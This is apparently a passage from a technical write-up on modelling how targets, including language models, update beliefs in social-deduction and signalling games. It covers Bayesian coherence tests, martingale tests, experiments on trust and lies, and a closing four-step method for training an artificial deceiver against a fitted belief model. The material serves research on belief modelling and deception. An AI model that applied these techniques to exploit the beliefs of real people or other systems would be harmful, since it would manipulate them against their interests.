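Measuring the target's own likelihoods can separate the explanations, for example by asking it how often wolves and villagers accuse innocent players. The test then checks whether the target's beliefs are consistent with one another, so a Bayesian with the wrong likelihoods passes. Running the regression with both sets of likelihoods shows how much of the error comes from the target's likelihoods and how much from the way it updates.

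### Correlate the observed and Bayesian updates

Tests of language models often use a correlation instead. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, introduced the Bayesian coherence coefficient,

coherence = Corr(new log odds − old log odds, log likelihood ratio).

Imran and colleagues took all the probabilities from the language model under test. In one of their examples, a text about literature continues with "My favourite author is". The prior odds are the ratio of the probabilities that the model gives to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the next words. The evidence is a statement that the speaker prefers reading social observers. Its likelihood for each author is the probability that the model gives to the statement after a text that names that author. The new odds are calculated in the same way as the prior odds,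 but after a text that includes the statement and doesn't name the author. They did this for 6,460 combinations of authors, professions and the like. Since the likelihoods also come from the model, this tests the model's consistency, and a model whose likelihoods are badly wrong could still score 1.

| Model | Parameters, billions | Coherence | Slope | Updates in the Bayesian direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
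| GPT-2, small | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2, large | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.31 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.91 between coherence and the logarithm of model size. But the slope, which corresponds to β, was below a half for every model. Between the two versions of GPT-2, coherence rose while the slope fell slightly. A modeller who saw only the coherence column might assume that Qwen's updates were about three quarters of the right size, when they were about half.

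A correlation can't detect updates that are the wrong size, since a target with β = 0.3 and no noise has a correlation of 1. It also can't detect a constant bias. A listener whose log odds change each turn by 0.5 plus 0.3 times the log likelihood ratio also has a correlation of 1. If its suspicion starts at 0.30, it rises to 0.45 after an accusation and to 0.39 after silence, but no Bayesian who expected only those two events could become more suspicious after both. The slope doesn't show this bias either, so the modeller should also report the intercept. Base-rate neglect is hard to recognise because, when starting beliefs vary, it lowers the correlation just as noise would and can leave the slope at 1.

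Imran and colleagues don't know why the slopes were so low. The slopes were lower when the model assigned the evidence a low probability, which suggests that the sentences used as evidence are part of the cause. A sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as its content, and the wording adds noise to the likelihoods that would lower the slope even for a Bayesian model.

The choice of measure may also explain a disagreement about whether scale helps. Fluri and colleagues (2023) found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect this is because the earlier test measured the size of errors, which can penalise a model for more confident predictions. Their own models had at most 15 billion parameters and no training beyond the initial text prediction, so their result may not apply to the much larger models that now act as agents.

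### Tests that need only the beliefs

Often the modeller has no likelihoods, such as the probability that a wolf would say "I just have a bad feeling about Anna". The modeller can still test the updates using the martingale property.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit the equation

change in belief = constant + M × old belief + error

to many pairs of beliefs. M should be zero for a correct Bayesian. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

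They applied the test to six language models that reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate language model rated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning from 0 to 1. M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, and averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. When M is 0.037, a model whose belief starts at 0.8 moves up by about 0.02 more in each step than one whose belief starts at 0.2. This difference is small but can add up over a long chain of reasoning.

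Random errors in the ratings probably didn't cause the positive M. An unusually high rating is likely to be followed by a lower one, so noise in the old belief pushes M below zero. M could still be positive because the models state overly cautious beliefs at first and then move to their actual ones, but forecasts were less accurate in the combinations where M was further from zero, which counts against this explanation. He and colleagues gave the models no new evidence between steps, so the experiment only covers how beliefs change through reasoning, not through listening to others. For a deception study, the result suggests that a target that reasons at length before voting may become more confident in its first suspicion.

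The other main test of this kind is Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of a belief's squared movement with the fall in its uncertainty, p(1 − p). For a single update from p to p′, algebra gives

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

For a correct Bayesian, this averages zero by the martingale property. If movement is larger, beliefs tend to drift back towards 0.5. In a single update from the correct prior, over-reaction and base-rate neglect have this effect, while under-reaction and overweighting the prior have the opposite effect. If the target starts at exactly 0.5, the right-hand side is zero whatever happens next, so the test can't detect an error there.

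Here are the results for five listeners who each hear one speaker, starting from 0.30. The slope uses the true likelihoods.

| Listener | Slope | Average new belief | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct Bayesian | 1 | 0.300 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Log-odds under-reaction, β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.0019 | 0.0025 |
| Trusts every speaker | 2.7 | 0.314 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
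| Ignores the prior | 1 | 0.492 | 0.047 | −0.030 |
| Ignores the speaker | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |

The credulous listener's beliefs move nearly seven times as far as the correct Bayesian's, but this movement exceeds its own fall in uncertainty by only 12%. The listener changes its mind too much and also becomes too certain, and these errors mostly cancel in the comparison. The listener that ignores the prior has a perfect slope, but its average belief jumps by 0.19 and its uncertainty grows. The listener that ignores the speaker passes both tests that use only beliefs, but fails the slope test. Modellers should run both the slope test and the belief-only tests when they can.

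Tests without likelihoods also need much more data. If every game starts at 0.30 and contains one speaker, the martingale and movement tests are the same test, because the excess movement is p − p′ multiplied by a constant. The credulous listener's average updated belief would be two standard errors from 0.30 after roughly 1,000 games, and the β = 0.5 listener's after about 2,900. A modeller who knew the likelihoods and could read the beliefs exactly would need only one accusation and one silence to find either slope.

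Longer sequences help, and a single extreme one can be informative. Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07. A player who swung back and forth between 0.1 and 0.9 four times during a game would exceed this. Bayesian updating is harder to reject when beliefs hardly move, because a Bayesian may gain confidence through many tiny steps when nothing happens. For samples of many updates, Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3.

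Noise in the reported beliefs is the biggest practical problem. If each report contains independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the average movement per update but doesn't change the average fall in uncertainty. The correct Bayesian in the table would then show a movement of 0.0125 against a fall of 0.0075, an apparent excess of 67%. This is a serious problem with language models because their reported probabilities can vary a lot between runs on the same case. To correct for it, the modeller can ask for each belief twice, in separate runs, and multiply the change in the first report by the change in the second, instead of squaring either change. The independent errors then average out.

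Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a representative survey of wage expectations and found that movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain so large an excess. By contrast, Augenblick and Rabin found that movement nearly equalled the fall in uncertainty in a large sports betting market, after they removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

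### Language models drift away from Bayes' rule during a game

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied the coherence coefficient to games with hidden information. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three models whose internal activations researchers can inspect, in three games:

- In a repeated matrix game, two players each choose A or B in every round, and the model has to work out which of two types its opponent is.
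- In a version of Kuhn poker with three players and 20 cards, it has to infer an opponent's card from the betting.
- In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know. The others try to identify the chameleon.

Sobotka and colleagues measured a model's "verbal" beliefs by asking it, and its "internal" beliefs by training a linear probe to predict the true answer from the model's activations just before it acted. The internal beliefs were more accurate than the verbal ones for four of the five quantities they tested, such as the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity.

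The internal beliefs were also more coherent than the verbal ones at the start of a game, but their coherence fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix game and by turn 3 in the other two. For Llama in the matrix game, the slope was close to 1 in early rounds and then dropped below 1, meaning the model kept moving in the right direction but by less and less. Slopes also declined in the other games and models.

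The matrix game provides the cleanest evidence because the prompt states the likelihoods. In one example, the opponent plays B with probability 0.72 if it is the first type and 0.37 if it is the second. Each B should therefore multiply the odds of the first type by 1.95, whatever the round. For poker and The Chameleon, Sobotka and colleagues took the likelihoods from the model playing the opponent. They told that model it held a different card or role and recorded the probabilities of its actions. The target never saw these probabilities, so low coherence in those games may mean that it misjudged how its opponents play rather than that it applied Bayes' rule badly.

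The slopes could fall for several reasons. The model may be tracking the opponent's average behaviour. Each new action changes an average less as the game goes on, whereas a Bayesian's log odds depend on a sum. The model may also avoid reporting near-certainty, which would leave its log odds little room to grow. Memory could also play a part, since in Llama's activations at round 15 the opponent's first and last actions were the easiest to decode and those in the middle the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues didn't separate these explanations, but a modeller would want to, because they imply different predictions for a long game.

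To check that the probe wasn't doing the inference itself, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. That predictor did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the model had done at least some of the inference. As with any belief decoded from activations, though, the model may not use the information that the probe finds.

More recent models show the same drift. In the matrix game, the verbal beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all released before April 2026, declined in coherence and slope over the rounds. The decline was slower for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered. Even for these models, a β measured in the first few rounds would therefore be too high later, so the modeller should estimate β separately for early and late rounds.

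Other tests of language models also give mixed results, which seem to depend on the task. In two studies cited by He and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found roughly Bayesian updating after many coin flips, despite a biased prior, while Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that models did not learn a user's preferences over several rounds the way a Bayesian would. Social games are much more like the preference task than the coin flips.

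### How language models respond to accusations

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, ran an experiment very close to the accusation example. They generated 200 seven-player games of Werewolf between language models and picked out 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They showed the games, from the viewpoint of a surviving villager, to 40 configurations of open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). After reading the message, it reported how far its view of each had shifted, also from −3 to +3.

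Models became more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser. When the accuser was a villager, a direct accusation shifted the models' view of the accused by 0.98 on average, compared with 0.49 for a milder expression of suspicion. When the accuser was a wolf, the shifts were 0.74 and 0.30. The next table groups the shifts by how much the observer already trusted the accuser.

| Observer's earlier view of the accuser | Villager accuses, all models | Wolf accuses, all models | Wolf accuses, models with at least 30 billion parameters |
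| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.12 |

Trusted wolves were about as persuasive as trusted villagers. Because the observer can't see the accuser's role, a correct Bayesian has to respond in the same way to a wolf and a villager who have earned the same trust and say the same thing. The similar values, 0.94 and 0.96, are therefore no evidence against Bayes' rule, although Yang and colleagues regard them as a failure to consider that the accuser may be mistaken or lying. To show that the models were too credulous, one would have to compare the size of the shift with how often trusted accusers turn out to be right.

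The effect of distrust is more revealing. In the accusation example, a Bayesian listener who is 90% sure that the speaker is honest raises its belief that X is a wolf from 0.30 to 0.53. At 50%, the belief doesn't change, and at 30%, it falls to 0.20. When the accuser was a wolf, the average model still moved slightly towards the accusation, while the largest models moved slightly away from it. The largest models' response looks more Bayesian, but how far they should have moved depends on how often wolves in these games accuse one another.

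Whether trust in the accuser should grow also depends on the likelihoods. In the example, an accusation makes the speaker look less honest, because liars accuse X 45% of the time and honest speakers 35%. A Bayesian agent would trust the speaker more if it believed that villagers accuse people more often than wolves do. Yang and colleagues recorded the true roles, so a modeller could check this belief by counting each team's accusations.

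The data don't allow the stricter tests. Ratings from −3 to +3 aren't probabilities, so they give no log odds for a regression. Yang and colleagues also showed each model its earlier rating, which may have anchored the new one. Most importantly, they measured beliefs only after accusations. Without beliefs measured after silence, a modeller can't check whether any Bayesian could hold these beliefs, or run a martingale test. A follow-up could fix this by asking for probabilities before and after randomly chosen turns, including turns without an accusation.

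### A good model of beliefs may not predict actions

Even a perfect model of a target's beliefs may fail to predict its actions. In the matrix game, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the action with the highest expected payoff given the belief that the probe had decoded. That action would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama got only 34% of the way from random choice to the best possible play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

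Some of the reasons had nothing to do with the opponent. The model often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled "A", but a much lower probability when it was labelled "B". Sobotka and colleagues also altered the activations to push the internal belief towards a particular opponent strategy. In the matrix game, this moved the model's play towards what it would do against that strategy in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was close to chance.

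The gap between models' stated beliefs and their actions is smaller in newer models but still exists. In games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by acting on its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of cases. With three actions, the share rose to 28.1%.

A model can also act well when its beliefs are inaccurate. In the hardest version of the matrix game, where Llama had to derive each type's strategy from that type's payoffs, it chose the best action 94% of the time, even though its beliefs about the opponent's type were least accurate in this version. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type. A modeller who inferred Llama's beliefs from its actions would have overestimated how accurate they were.

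*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same gap by using an external program to supply agents' beliefs. The program follows a nine-player game of Werewolf and updates each agent's probabilities for the other players' roles. For each event, it multiplies a weight for that type of event by the direction of the evidence and the credibility of its source, then adds the result to the log odds. Gao and colleagues chose the weights by hand and describe the method as inspired by Bayes' rule, not as an exact posterior.

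In 200 pairs of games with matched random seeds, showing these beliefs to all the agents raised the win rate of the villagers' side from 0.205 to 0.390. Yet the agents' choices matched the program's top suspect only 21% of the time. That figure probably understates how much the villagers' side used the beliefs, because it includes wolves, who know their teammates and have good reason not to vote for them. The match rate was 37% when only the villagers' side saw the beliefs and 9% when only the wolves did.

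It is still unclear why the beliefs helped. The villagers' side won more often when only the wolves saw the beliefs (0.313) than when only the villagers' side did (0.253). If better beliefs simply led to better votes, one would expect the reverse. The beliefs may have changed how the agents talked or made them more cautious. For example, the player with a poison that can kill anyone used it in 11 games instead of 29. Instructing agents more firmly to follow the top suspect raised the rate at which they did so only from 25% to 28% and did not improve the win rate. Without these comparisons, readers would naturally have credited the higher win rate to better inference.

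Wolff and Folli (2024) point out in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* that people in experiments also choose the best response to their own stated beliefs less often than plausible error rates would suggest. They tested whether uncertainty about those beliefs is part of the reason.

A deceiver who wants to avoid a vote or a shot therefore needs to model how the target's beliefs turn into actions, as well as the beliefs themselves. The modeller can estimate this relationship from the same games by recording the target's belief just before each decision and calculating how often the target votes against a suspect at each level of belief. A small error in β will rarely change the outcome if the target votes against suspects only slightly more often at a belief of 0.6 than at 0.4, but it can decide the game if the target's votes switch sharply at 0.5.

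## Test the model against an agent that deceives

A belief model can fit ordinary play well and still fail against a deceiver, because the deceiver chooses what the target sees. Suppose a modeller uses the credulous listener, which assumes every speaker is honest, to model a target. The model predicts that the target's belief that X is a wolf will be 0.60 after one accusation and 0.84 after two. The real target does the same unless both accusations come from the same speaker, in which case it ignores the second and stays at 0.60. If such repeats make up 5% of the messages in ordinary play, they add only 0.012 to the model's average error. But a deceiver that plans with the model and needs the target's belief to exceed 0.8 will repeat its accusation in every game, and the prediction will be too high by 0.24 each time.

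Planning makes errors of this kind likely. A deceiver picks the action with the largest predicted effect, and the prediction may be large because the action works or because the model overestimates its effect. A deceiver that can compare more actions is more likely to find one whose effect the model overestimates.

### What Bayes' rule forbids

A single liar can mislead a correct Bayesian, but speakers can't mislead it on average. The table shows the average belief that X is a wolf when X is innocent. Both listeners start at 0.30, and the correct Bayesian always uses the true share of liars, which is 30% in the first three rows.

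| Who speaks | Correct Bayesian | Credulous listener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An honest speaker | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| A liar | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Anyone, when 30% of speakers are liars | 0.289 | 0.286 |
| Anyone, when 60% of speakers are liars | 0.297 | 0.34 |

A liar accuses an innocent X with probability 0.6, so the correct Bayesian's average after hearing one is 0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × 0.23 = 0.34. Honest speakers more than make up for this. They always will, because the average belief in X's innocence when X is innocent is

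Σ P(e | innocent) × P(innocent | e) = P(innocent) × Σ P(e | innocent)² / P(e) ≥ P(innocent).

The last sum is the average of the squared ratio (P(e | innocent) / P(e))². The ratio itself averages 1, and the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so the sum is at least 1.

The credulous listener lacks this protection. When 30% of speakers are liars, its suspicion of innocent players does not rise on average, but it does once liars make up more than about 38% of speakers.

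The limit covers everyone who might have spoken, so a rare deceiver can escape it. When X is innocent, the likelihood ratio in favour of X being a wolf averages exactly 1:

Σ P(e | innocent) × [P(e | wolf) / P(e | innocent)] = Σ P(e | wolf) = 1.

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach k at most 1/k of the time. For likelihood ratios, the same limit applies to reaching k at any point in a game, however long. The odds must grow 21-fold for the belief that X is guilty to climb from 0.30 to 0.90, so this can happen in at most 4.8% of the games in which X is innocent. If one speaker makes all the statements in a game and 30% of speakers are liars, a liar can succeed in at most 0.048/0.30, or 16%, of the games where a liar speaks and X is innocent. If only 1% of speakers are liars, the calculation sets no limit, and a liar might succeed every time.

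The protection also depends on up-to-date likelihoods. The predictor that learned from a population with 30% liars and then faced one with 60% would have an average belief of 0.31 when X is innocent, which is above its prior.

The result is stronger in games where the speaker and the listener want opposite things and sending a message doesn't directly affect either player's payoff. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, explains that in equilibrium, where each player's expectations about the other are correct, the listener ignores the message. The listener would use an informative message to do better, which would make the speaker worse off, so the speaker would prefer to send an uninformative one. Yet in 1944 the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans overdefended Calais while the real invasion went to Normandy.

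A study that assumes correct Bayesian targets can therefore explain the occasional successful lie or a rare liar who often succeeds. To explain systematic deception, it needs a target with wrong likelihoods or a different update rule. The models below use wrong likelihoods.

### Targets that know only averages

In *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010), each target groups situations into classes and knows only an opponent's average behaviour in each class. These averages are correct in equilibrium, but the target wrongly assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in every situation within a class. It then applies Bayes' rule under that assumption, which makes it a misspecified Bayesian.

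An earlier version, Ettinger and Jehiel's *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005), illustrates the idea with eye contact. Suppose half of all people are manipulative. Manipulators slightly dislike making eye contact and everyone else slightly enjoys it. In 80% of encounters nothing is at stake, so manipulators look away. In the other 20%, the target decides whether to do the other person a favour, and manipulators make eye contact too.

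Overall, manipulators make eye contact in 20% of encounters, and honest people always do. A target that knows only these averages concludes that someone who makes eye contact is honest with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.83. If it grants favours above a probability of, say, 0.7, every manipulator gets one. But when a favour is at stake, manipulators always make eye contact too, so the correct probability is 0.5.

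The target's belief is too low when nothing is at stake and too high when a manipulator has something to gain. The modeller has to test these two kinds of encounter separately to detect the errors. Across all the encounters, 83% of the people who make eye contact are honest, so the target's belief is calibrated on average and a pooled test would find no error.

The same mistake can hurt a target in a zero-sum game, where a fully rational player can guarantee itself a minimum expected payoff. In Ettinger and Jehiel's example, a rational opponent plays "up" in the first of two rounds and "down" in the second, while a simpler type of opponent plays "up" twice. The target knows that the rational type plays each action half the time, but not in which order. After seeing "up" in the first round, it raises its estimated probability of facing the simpler type from 1/2 to 2/3, although both types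 always start with "up". It then prepares for another "up" and loses heavily if the opponent is rational and plays "down". It loses 10 points on average over the two rounds, but could have limited its expected loss to 7.8.

### An experiment on trust before an important lie

People seem to make this mistake too. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016), students in Paris played a 20-period game. In each period, a sender saw whether a hidden state was 0 or 1 and reported it, truthfully or falsely, to a receiver. The receiver then chose a number between 0 and 1, with higher earnings the closer the number was to the state, and afterwards learned the state. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

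One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's choice was from the truth. They had to lie in about half the periods but could choose which ones. Receivers knew the share of machines and the overall rate of lying, but not what the human senders earned. The payoffs gave receivers a reason to choose the number that matched their belief, so the distance between the message and the choice is roughly the probability the receiver assigned to the message being a lie.

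A receiver who assumes that human senders lie at random half the time should become steadily more trusting as true messages arrive. Its probability of a lie falls from 0.40 in the first period to 0.33, 0.25, 0.17 and finally 0.10 in the fifth. In fact, 27.5% of human senders told the truth four times and lied in the fifth period, and almost none told the truth in all five. After four true messages, the probability that the fifth was false was therefore about

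0.8 × 0.275 / (0.8 × 0.275 + 0.2) = 0.52.

Receivers who had seen four true messages put the probability of a lie at about 0.28 on average, almost the same as in the fourth period. In the other periods before any lie, they trusted the sender too little. A modeller who fitted one level of trust to all these periods could conclude that receivers were too suspicious, and miss that they were far too trusting after four true messages, when it mattered most.

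The average also combines two kinds of receiver. In 59% of the 125 cases with four true messages, the receiver kept growing more trusting through the fifth period. In 24%, the receiver grew more trusting at first but became wary in the fifth. The first group averaged 627 points over the five periods and the second 701. Choosing 0.5 every time, which amounts to ignoring the sender, would have earned 675.

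In some sessions receivers also reported the probability that they were facing a machine. After one true message, the first group put it close to 0.5, when the actual figure was about 0.3. The wary group's estimate rose sharply after a true message in the fifth period, as it should if they expected human senders to lie then. The first group treated that message as no more informative than the one before. These reports are better evidence for a difference in beliefs than the choices alone, since receivers might have been cautious in the fifth period simply because more was at stake.

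In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) conclude that a model in which three quarters of players reason coarsely and one quarter are fully rational fits most of the results. But when the game ended after the fifth period, only 5% of human senders used the tactic, which neither the coarse model nor the standard equilibrium predicts. The share of coarse targets measured in one game may not hold in another.

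### Credulous targets and targets with shallow models

Other models start with credulous players. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) uses the D-Day deception to study lies about intentions when only some players are rational. The less sophisticated players take messages literally, or expect others to do so, and reason only a few steps from there. Sophisticated players know how common each kind of player is. As Crawford later summarised the results, messages make no difference when sophisticated players are common, but when they are rare, sophisticated senders choose the message that fools the most common kind of unsophisticated receiver. Sophisticated receivers may then also defend the wrong place, but their expectations are correct given the mix of senders, so this doesn't break the limit on deceiving a correct Bayesian.

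Crawford also describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010). They analysed it with a model similar to that one and to a related model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007). In the experiment, a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and reports a number to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants to pick the number the sender saw, while the sender wants the receiver to pick a number b higher.

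Suppose b is 1 and the true number is 2. If the sender expects the receiver to believe the report, the sender reports 3. A receiver who expects this subtracts 1 and correctly picks 2. But if the sender expects the receiver to subtract 1, the sender reports 4, and the same receiver picks 3, as the sender wanted. The receiver has reasoned correctly from a wrong model of the sender, and loses to a sender who reasons one step further.

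In the experiment, nobody deviated much from equilibrium when b was 0. When b was 1 or 2, senders exaggerated, though less than in equilibrium. Receivers discounted the reports, but not by enough, so they picked numbers that were too high given how senders behaved. A modeller who assumed either full trust or equilibrium play would have been wrong about the receivers.

Computer scientists study similar gaps in reasoning with interactive partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). A POMDP describes an agent that can't see the full state of its environment and plans using a Bayesian belief about that state. In the interactive version, the belief also covers other agents and what they believe, down to a fixed depth. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) extends this framework to messages. The listener's update depends on how well informed and sincere the speaker is,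 and the listener judges sincerity by working out what a speaker with given goals would choose to say. Agents at the lowest level of the nested models take messages literally, and no agent at any level can model another as more sophisticated than itself.

The shallow agent's hypotheses therefore don't include a deeper opponent. Bayesian updating can't correct this, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

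*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates a deceiver in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if not, both get nothing. The receiver thinks the sender must be one of three types. One makes random offers. The other two start with offers near zero and raise them after a rejection, but one insists on keeping at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5.

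A sender that models this receiver opens with a fairly high offer. The two demanding types would rarely do so, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. Rejecting a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the receiver's best policy is to accept everything, and the deceiver then cuts its offers sharply. The deceiver got 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much the deceiver wanted to keep.

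The receiver stays convinced that the sender is random because every sequence of offers is equally likely from a random sender. Yet a random sender would make ten offers in a row of 0.1 or less only about 4 times in 100 million. Bayes' rule compares the receiver's hypotheses with one another and doesn't test whether the best of them fits the offers well.

### An alarm for opponents outside the model

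Alon and colleagues give the receiver that missing test. In each round, it simulates 200 sequences of offers for each type of sender on its list and makes two checks:

- *Is the behaviour typical?* The receiver compresses the real offers and the simulated ones with gzip, a common file-compression program. If the real sequence is much easier or harder to compress than the simulated ones, the type fails. For example, a sender that keeps repeating one offer produces a sequence that compresses too well to be random.
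- *Is the reward typical?* The receiver compares its total reward so far with the totals it would have earned against that type. Unusually high totals fail as well as low ones.

A type that fails either check stays off the list. Once no types are left, the receiver stops acting on its beliefs and rejects every further offer. This hurts both players, but a deceiver that can predict it has a reason to behave better.

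The deceiver still pretended to be random, but it varied its offers and made some higher ones to avoid setting off the alarm. With one setting of the two checks, the ratio of the deceiver's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Against the less demanding deceiver, the best settings roughly doubled the receiver's average reward per round, from 0.1 to 0.2. Against the more demanding one, the receiver averaged more than 0.1 only with the loosest setting. With stricter settings, the alarm ended the exchange early and both players earned less.

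False alarms were common. Against a random sender, even the loosest setting lowered the receiver's average reward from 0.5 to about 0.4. The false-alarm probability at that setting was described only as "lower than 0.5", and at the strictest settings it was close to 1. If a single setting gained 0.1 per round against the less demanding deceiver and lost 0.1 against a random sender, the alarm would raise the average reward only where such deceivers were more common than random senders.

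The second game is zero-sum. The row player knows which of two payoff tables is in use, and the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. A deceptive row player opens with the move an honest player would make under the other table. The column player then picks the column that would be safe under that table but loses 4 points a round under the real one. On average, this put the deceiver 7 points ahead. A column player with a still deeper model recognised the trick and used it to win 2 points a round.

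Alon and colleagues gave the alarm to the row player in this last pairing. Payoffs stayed hidden until the end, so the row player could check only whether the column player's behaviour was typical. When it detected atypical behaviour, it switched to the strategy with the best worst-case payoff, which here meant playing honestly. Both players then earned zero.

The alarm has limits that matter outside these simulations. It relies on the assumption that a surprising opponent must be more sophisticated, but an honest opponent could also trigger it if the target's priors were wrong. A deceiver that imitates a familiar type closely enough will pass both checks. Unusual behaviour is also harder to recognise when ordinary opponents are more erratic.

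Targets with such an alarm are also hard to model correctly. Until the alarm is triggered, the target acts on exact Bayesian beliefs, so a model fitted only to games in which it was never triggered would not predict the switch. A deceiver that planned with this model would keep making low offers to a receiver that had started to reject everything.

### Whether experience repairs the model

A target that later learns the truth can correct its likelihoods. The credulous listener expects 20% of speakers to accuse an innocent player, but 32% do. It would need to count about 60 such cases before the difference reached two standard errors. Someone who plays often could realistically reach that number, provided the liars don't change their strategy in the meantime.

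The deceiver can make the necessary evidence much rarer by lying only on important occasions. In the experiment with 20 periods, a receiver got 20 observations per game of how often senders lie, but only one of what they do in the fifth period. The receiver could learn about the tactic only if the first four messages were true. Jehiel (2026) argues more generally in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* that people in a complex environment have expectations about so many situations that they are unlikely to gather enough evidence to correct every mistake, so they rely on summary statistics.

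The experiment supports this view, although it lasted only a few rounds. Ettinger and Jehiel found no clear overall trend over five repetitions of the basic game, even though receivers learned the truth after every message. Personal experience did seem to matter. Among receivers who had already met a sender using the tactic, 36% were wary in the fifth period, compared with 18% of those who hadn't.

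Learning was faster when receivers also knew that human senders profited from their mistakes. The last two columns give senders' average points over the first five periods:

| Rounds | Receivers who kept trusting | Receivers who became wary | Senders using the tactic | Other senders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First two | 53% | 17% | 386 | 278 |
| Last three | 32% | 31% | 285 | 298 |

By the later rounds, the tactic had lost its advantage. Knowing the senders' motive probably helped receivers recognise the pattern, since a lie after four true messages could otherwise look like bad luck. This suggests a modeller should record what targets know about a deceiver's goals as well as how much they have played.

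Targets may still not end up as correct Bayesians. According to Crawford, "even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium" with enough repetition, but the situation has to stay the same (be stationary). A deceiver whose tactic stops working has a reason to try another. The likelihoods the target has learned then describe the old tactic, and so do the modeller's if they come from the same games.

Some targets also have no chance to learn. Ettinger and Jehiel point out that inexperienced people keep replacing experienced ones. A network with fixed weights can adapt only as far as it learned to in training, and a language model that starts each game without a record of earlier ones cannot learn from them. For such targets, a model fitted to early games may stay accurate for longer than it would for people who play repeatedly.

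### Fit the model, then train a deceiver against it

The most direct test is to let a deceiver look for the model's errors. Ettinger and Jehiel's data allow a rough version of this, with people choosing the deceptions. A sender who expected every receiver to reason coarsely would predict that telling the truth four times and then lying earns 441 points over five periods. The model with one quarter rational players predicts 371, and the tactic earned 362. This is a fair test because Ettinger and Jehiel estimated the share of rational players from how often senders used the tactic, not from what it earned.

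The model was less accurate about the alternative. It predicted 235 points for senders whose first lie came earlier, but they earned 297, perhaps because receivers guessed erratically after a lie. The tactic's predicted advantage was therefore 136 points, while its real advantage was 65. The model ranked the two options correctly but predicted about twice the actual difference between them. A sender who relied on it would have been wrong to give up 100 points elsewhere to use the tactic.

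With an artificial deceiver, the full test has four steps:

1. *Fit the belief model on ordinary play.* The modeller records the target's beliefs before and after each observation, fits the likelihoods and any other parameters, and measures the error on games left out of the fitting.
2. *Train a deceiver against the model.* The target stays fixed, and the deceiver earns its reward from the beliefs that the model predicts. It never sees the target's real beliefs.
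3. *Play the deceiver against the real target.* The modeller records the predicted and the actual belief after every action. Predictions should start from the same information that the deceiver would have in use, which may or may not include the target's current belief.
4. *Compare the errors.* The modeller compares the error in these games with the error on ordinary play, and the change in belief that the deceiver planned with the change it achieved.

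In the example at the start of this section, the error on ordinary play would be small. The trained deceiver would plan to raise the belief from 0.30 to 0.84 but would raise it only to 0.60, which is 56% of the planned change. If the deceiver only had to choose between accusing X and saying nothing, the model would still have given the right answer.

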